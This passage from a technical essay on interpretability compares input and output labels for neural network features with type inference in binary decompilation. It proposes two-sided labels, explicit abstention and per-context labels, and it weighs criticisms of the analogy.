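This doesn't contradict the counts, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches between a feature and a broad topic. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball is more likely to promote words that match its input label than a feature that activates on the single word "contact". They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, while AxBench used one value for all of them, so some of their gain over AxBench probably doesn't come from labels. But the features they selected also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their old Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the choice of feature matters as well as the wording of its label. Someone who wants to steer towards a broad topic can reasonably start from activating texts, then read some steered text before relying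 on the feature.

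## Does an output label do for a feature what an inferred type does for a value?

An output label does only part of what an inferred type does. Type inference relies on the rule that a value must suit the operations that use it, and networks have no such rule. Nobody appears to have tested the comparison directly, so the arguments for and against it rest on analysis of how the two kinds of method work.

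### What a mismatch means

When a program copies a value, the bits stay the same. If one instruction produces a value and a later one passes a copy to `strlen`, the type at the source has to fit the type at the use, because `strlen` will read memory at whatever address it receives. An analysis can therefore use evidence from one end to type the other. If the two ends clash, the cause may be a bug, a deliberate cast, an optimisation or a mistake in the analysis. Noonan and colleagues designed Retypd to allow for mistakes in the analysis. They point out that producing a correct disassembly of a stripped binary is equivalent to the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve in general. Retypd can therefore never be guaranteed the right instructions.

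A network also carries a feature's vector forward, but a later layer can't receive the wrong kind of vector, because it can multiply any vector by its weights and get a valid list of numbers. Nothing in the network fails the way `strlen` crashes when given an integer. A feature that activates on one concept and promotes another therefore breaks no rule, and the high rates of disagreement in both published counts aren't a sign that anything went wrong.

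The weights themselves show no fixed relation between the two ends either. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the direction that a neuron detects, $w_{\text{in}}$, with the direction that it adds to the residual stream, $w_{\text{out}}$:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}}) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

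A cosine near 1 means the neuron adds more of what it detected, which is called enrichment. A cosine near −1 means it removes what it detected, which is called depletion. Across 12 models, enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. So the usual relation between a neuron's trigger and its effect changes with depth, whereas a copy instruction means the same thing anywhere in a program. But the cosine compares directions, not concepts, so two neurons with the same cosine could still need very different labels.

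Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues, who found that several scores for input labels correlated negatively with a score based on intervention. If that holds generally, a feature with a clear trigger is, if anything, less likely to have an effect that is easy to describe.

Disagreement between two pieces of evidence about the same end of a feature, its inputs or its outputs, is a useful warning and the closest thing in a network to a type clash. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary critical of the whole field, recounts a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. With a different dataset, the pattern vanished and other kinds of sentences activated the neuron most. Both sets of sentences show what triggers the neuron, so a label that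 fits only one set is wrong or incomplete.

### A pair of labels as a function signature

A function's signature gives the types of its input and output, which can differ without contradiction. `strlen`, for example, takes a pointer to characters and returns an unsigned integer. DAFI's descriptions have the same form. Liu and colleagues report one feature that activates on currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and another that activates on filenames and promotes "open", "sort" and "docx". These can be read as "currency → countries" and "filenames → file operations and formats". Liu and colleagues call this a mapping from activating semantics to output effects, but they don't connect it with types.

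The signature reading also shows what a cautious label would look like. Lee and colleagues give the standard rule for when one function type is a subtype of another:

$$\frac{T_1 <: S_1 \qquad S_2 <: T_2}{S_1 \to S_2 \;<:\; T_1 \to T_2}$$

A function can replace another if it accepts at least everything the other accepts and returns something at least as specific. Suppose a feature maps all currency terms to names of countries. The label "names of coins → names of places" is vague but true, because it covers fewer triggers and gives a broader effect. The label "words about money → countries in the Middle East" overclaims, because it covers too many triggers and gives too specific an effect. A cautious label therefore describes the triggers more narrowly and the effects more broadly.

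This rule is enough for someone who wants to know what the feature does when it activates, but someone who uses the feature as a detector also needs to know what doesn't activate it. A function's type gives no information about arguments outside its range. DAFI's tests on closely related texts address what the type leaves out, so a good input label has to give more information than a parameter type does.

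A second difference is that, strictly speaking, all the features in one layer have the same type, since each reads a vector and writes a vector of the same length. They differ in meaning, so their labels are more like Retypd's #FileDescriptor tag than `int`.

Some features suit the function reading better than others. A feed-forward neuron or a transcoder feature is a step that reads one vector and writes another. An SAE feature in the residual stream is a direction in the running total, which is closer to a stored value, as in Olah's analogy. Its input label summarises the combined work of all the earlier layers, and its output label summarises that of all the later ones. Similarly, describing the variable `c` in `foo` by what the user had typed and by what the program eventually printed would often give two different descriptions. Type inference avoids this problem by looking at the instructions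 next to the value, so part of the disagreement between feature labels may come from using inputs and outputs far from the feature.

If a feature's input and output labels differ, it may be unclear which one gives the feature's meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the *vehicle*, the internal component, from the *content*, what it represents, and treats what fixes the content as an open question. It could be the representation's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations. The paper also cites an argument by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses the information it carries. That supports collecting output evidence, but it makes use of the information a necessary condition and doesn't make the promoted words the content. For example,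 a feature that detects currency and promotes countries may well represent currency.

### What each method can reach

MaxAct resembles typing from an execution trace, since both cover only what was run. Lee and colleagues note that a tool can't reconcile REWARDS's two results for `foo` without analysing the program's branches. Combining results is easier with MaxAct, because the network carries out the same operations on all text and a researcher can therefore pool two collections.

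A feature that never activates is also easier to study than code that never runs. The SAE's encoder computes a number for each feature at every token, then sets the low numbers to zero. A researcher could rank texts by how close they came to activating a dead feature, whereas a trace contains nothing about a branch that the program skipped.

DAFI's short-context probing goes further by generating its own inputs, much as KLEE does for Howard. Liu and colleagues report that probing processes about 0.59 million token positions for one feature, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over a text corpus. The final input score was 88.5 when DAFI started from probing and 91.4 when it started from Neuronpedia's passages. As with TokenChange, probing saves computation only when there are few features to label.

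VocabProj resembles static analysis in that it does not require running the model and can describe features that never activate. But TIE follows a value through each instruction between its source and its use, while VocabProj skips all the layers between a feature and the output. VocabProj is more like the tools in Caballero and Lin's comparison that check whether a value's bits match a valid address, since it checks which rows of the output matrix a feature's vector matches. Both checks take little compute and can produce accidental matches. Methods that follow the weights from one component to the next, such as Liu and Deng's attention scores, are closer to static analysis than VocabProj is.

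TokenChange is like stopping a program in a debugger, overwriting a variable and resuming. This reaches behaviour that ordinary runs might miss, but it can also create states that never occur in them. Two Breakout networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* differ in how they behave in such states. The network written by Astra has decision units that always switch fully on or off, and the program decompiled from it matches it even on impossible boards. The network written by Claude Opus 5.5 uses much smaller weights, so its units can be partly on, and exact rules for it hold only on boards that can occur in a game. A trained language model is presumably more like the second network, so a label based on an extreme clamp may not hold in ordinary use.

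### Where the evidence starts

Type inference gets its known types from calls to library functions, which occur throughout a program. Noonan and colleagues give the example of `fclose`, which closes an open file and takes a pointer to a FILE record. If the code passes the address X+4 to `fclose`, then X may point to a structure that holds such a file pointer four bytes in. One call can therefore reveal the type of a field that the program uses in many other places. Subtype constraints pass this evidence along exactly, however long the chain of constraints.

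In a network, only the tokens have a known meaning, and they lie only at the input and output. Influence also doesn't chain the way subtyping does. Suppose feature A strengthens feature B in texts about money, and B promotes "shore" in texts about rivers. A may still never promote "shore", so a method that joined the two links would give A a false label.

Researchers could try to create known points in the middle by testing some features thoroughly and using them to label others. Florian Magin, who works on automated reverse engineering, makes a related suggestion in a comment on Nanda's notes. Decompilers turn a program into graphs and then replace familiar patterns with larger units, for example by recognising a tangle of instructions as an optimised copy of `strcpy`. Magin thinks the later steps, where patterns are replaced, might transfer to networks better than the earlier ones. One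 difficulty he sees is that compilers usually keep functions separate to save space, while a network probably won't. He suggests the induction head as a recognisable unit. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what followed it. He says he hasn't studied the idea closely.

Known points in the middle would also spread errors, as equalities did in Retypd's early versions, but no crashes or contradictions would expose them. Each label should at least come with a record of the labels it depends on, so that when one proves wrong, a researcher can find the others that relied on it.

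### How the answer is reported

TIE can report an interval and Retypd a union, but an explainer model normally writes one confident sentence however good its evidence is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their output-based and combined labels were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt. Hex-Rays also prints only one type, so giving a single answer is a reporting choice open to both fields rather than a difference between programs and networks.

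A feature label could be given as a range, something like TIE's interval. Suppose a feature activates on "peso", "dinar" and "shilling" but not on "loan" or "salary". These results support any label from "these three currencies" up to "money words other than loans and pay". Further tests would narrow the range. It would be less exact than TIE's interval, because words have no agreed hierarchy like TIE's lattice and the feature might activate on an untested word outside the range.

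### Three practices that might transfer

*Two-sided labels* are the easiest to adopt, since DAFI and the side-by-side format that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested already provide them. Some Neuronpedia labels use both kinds of evidence but merge them into one phrase, which can leave out the input or output side. Neuronpedia labels one feature "Get it right", although the explainer was given the promoted tokens as well as the activating texts. According to DAFI, the feature promotes "first", "primera" and "attempt", as in getting something right the first time.

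The output half may be harder to write than the input half. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same task on 25 features without a budget limit. It scored 94.0 on inputs and 54.8 on outputs, and used 13.3 million language model tokens per feature.

To show that the two-sided format itself helps, an experiment would have to compare merged and two-sided labels that the same language model wrote from the same evidence, in the same number of words. Readers would then use the labels to predict which unseen texts activate the feature, and to pick out the text that the model under study wrote with the feature turned up. If two-sided labels help, the gain should be largest for features whose two ends express different concepts. An equal gain for features like the one for construction materials, where both ends express one concept, would suggest that the format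 has some other advantage.

*An explicit "unsupported"* has a good precedent in programs, since REWARDS became much more accurate when Lee and colleagues stopped it from guessing. For features, the closest published equivalent is DAFI's Break category, but that concerns the link between two labels that have both passed. DAFI marks each description as passing or failing, but when its attempts run out, it returns its best complete set, including parts that failed. Of the 250 features in its main pool, 35 lacked a passing label at one or both ends, and a reader who saw only the descriptions wouldn't know which.

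Researchers could test the explainer by giving it some genuine evidence and some token lists shuffled between unrelated features, and counting how often it names a theme for the shuffled lists. They would then let it answer "unsupported" and measure the accuracy of the labels it still gives. They should compare this accuracy with what they get by dropping the same number of labels at random, because abstaining often but indiscriminately does not, on average, make the remaining labels more accurate.

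A label for each context would be the counterpart of a type scheme, which Retypd instantiates separately at each call. DAFI already measures a feature's effect in texts that activate it, but it combines the results from up to five texts into one output description. Listing separate labels would be a first step, but as with the wrappers around `malloc`, only a rule with a variable applies to new cases.

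The currency feature would be a good place to look for such a rule. It may promote the same countries after every currency, or it may promote Mexico after "peso" and Iraq after "dinar". The feature's own vector points in the same direction in every text, so its direct contribution favours the same words each time. Any matching would have to come from later layers that combine the feature with the rest of the text. Let $\Delta_{c,k}$ be the rise in the score of country $k$ when a researcher turns the feature up by a fixed amount in a text about the currency of country $c$. For $n$ countries, each with its own currency, the amount of matching is

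$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \Delta_{c,c} \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k \neq c} \Delta_{c,k}$$

If matched countries rise by 2 on average and unmatched ones by 0.5, $D$ is 1.5, and "promotes the country that uses the currency" is a better label than "promotes countries". If each country rises by the same amount whatever the currency, $D$ is zero. It stays at zero even if some texts respond more strongly than others or some countries' scores rise more easily. The rule would then have to predict the results for currencies not used in writing it. Per-context labels almost automatically fit old data better, so only new texts can show a benefit.

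### Is the likeness only verbal?

Anything with causes and effects has sources and uses, so the comparison might show only that the two fields share a few words. No published criticism seems to address type inference and feature labels together, but a good deal addresses the broader comparison between networks and programs.

Part of the question is how loosely people use the comparison. *Mechanistic?* (2024) dates the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to 2021, and that definition already used the comparison with binaries. Researchers have since applied the term to almost any inspection of a model's internals, and current work rarely mentions causality. A MaxAct label fits this wider meaning but does little of what the original definition describes.

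A commentary in AI Frontiers makes a stronger objection, that networks are complex systems more like the weather than clockwork, and that people only assume they contain processes a person could understand. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so a summary short enough to understand must leave out rare cases, which often carry the risks. The commentary cites work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

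Williams and colleagues reply to the charge of reductionism that mechanisms exist at several levels, as cells and organs do, and that a mechanistic explanation needn't favour the lowest. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the comparison between labels and types. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. SAEs trained with different settings can split what looked like one feature into several, and researchers have no agreed basis for choosing between the results, so a feature label may hold only for the dictionary that the feature came from. A C program, by contrast, was written with a particular set of variables, even when no tool can recover them exactly.

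Attempts to turn whole networks into programs give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra reproduced the behaviour of a Breakout network that had been written rather than trained, even when nobody told them it played a game. They worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 named the ball, its trail and the paddle. Naming these from the weights alone is very close to what a reverse engineer does with a stripped binary. Trained networks have been harder to translate. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes attempts to translate small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to express what transformers compute. Some models of very different sizes could be translated, while others with similar designs differed in whether they could be. Restricting the inputs to lengths that the models handled perfectly allowed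 a translation for three of the six models tested this way, but the resulting programs wouldn't match the models on longer inputs.

The objection about rare cases applies especially to labels. A label summarises a feature's strongest or most common behaviour, whereas a type constraint covers all the code that the analysis reached, including branches that rarely run. An output label is therefore more like an analyst's comment on decompiled code than a type the decompiler inferred.

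Two of the three practices, describing both ends of a process and admitting ignorance, are good habits in any field and don't depend on the comparison to programs. The third, a rule with a variable, comes more directly from type schemes. If later layers do fill in such variables for many features, researchers will have learned something from the comparison that a list of promoted words can't show. If $D$ is near zero almost everywhere, the objection that the likeness is only verbal will be much harder to answer.
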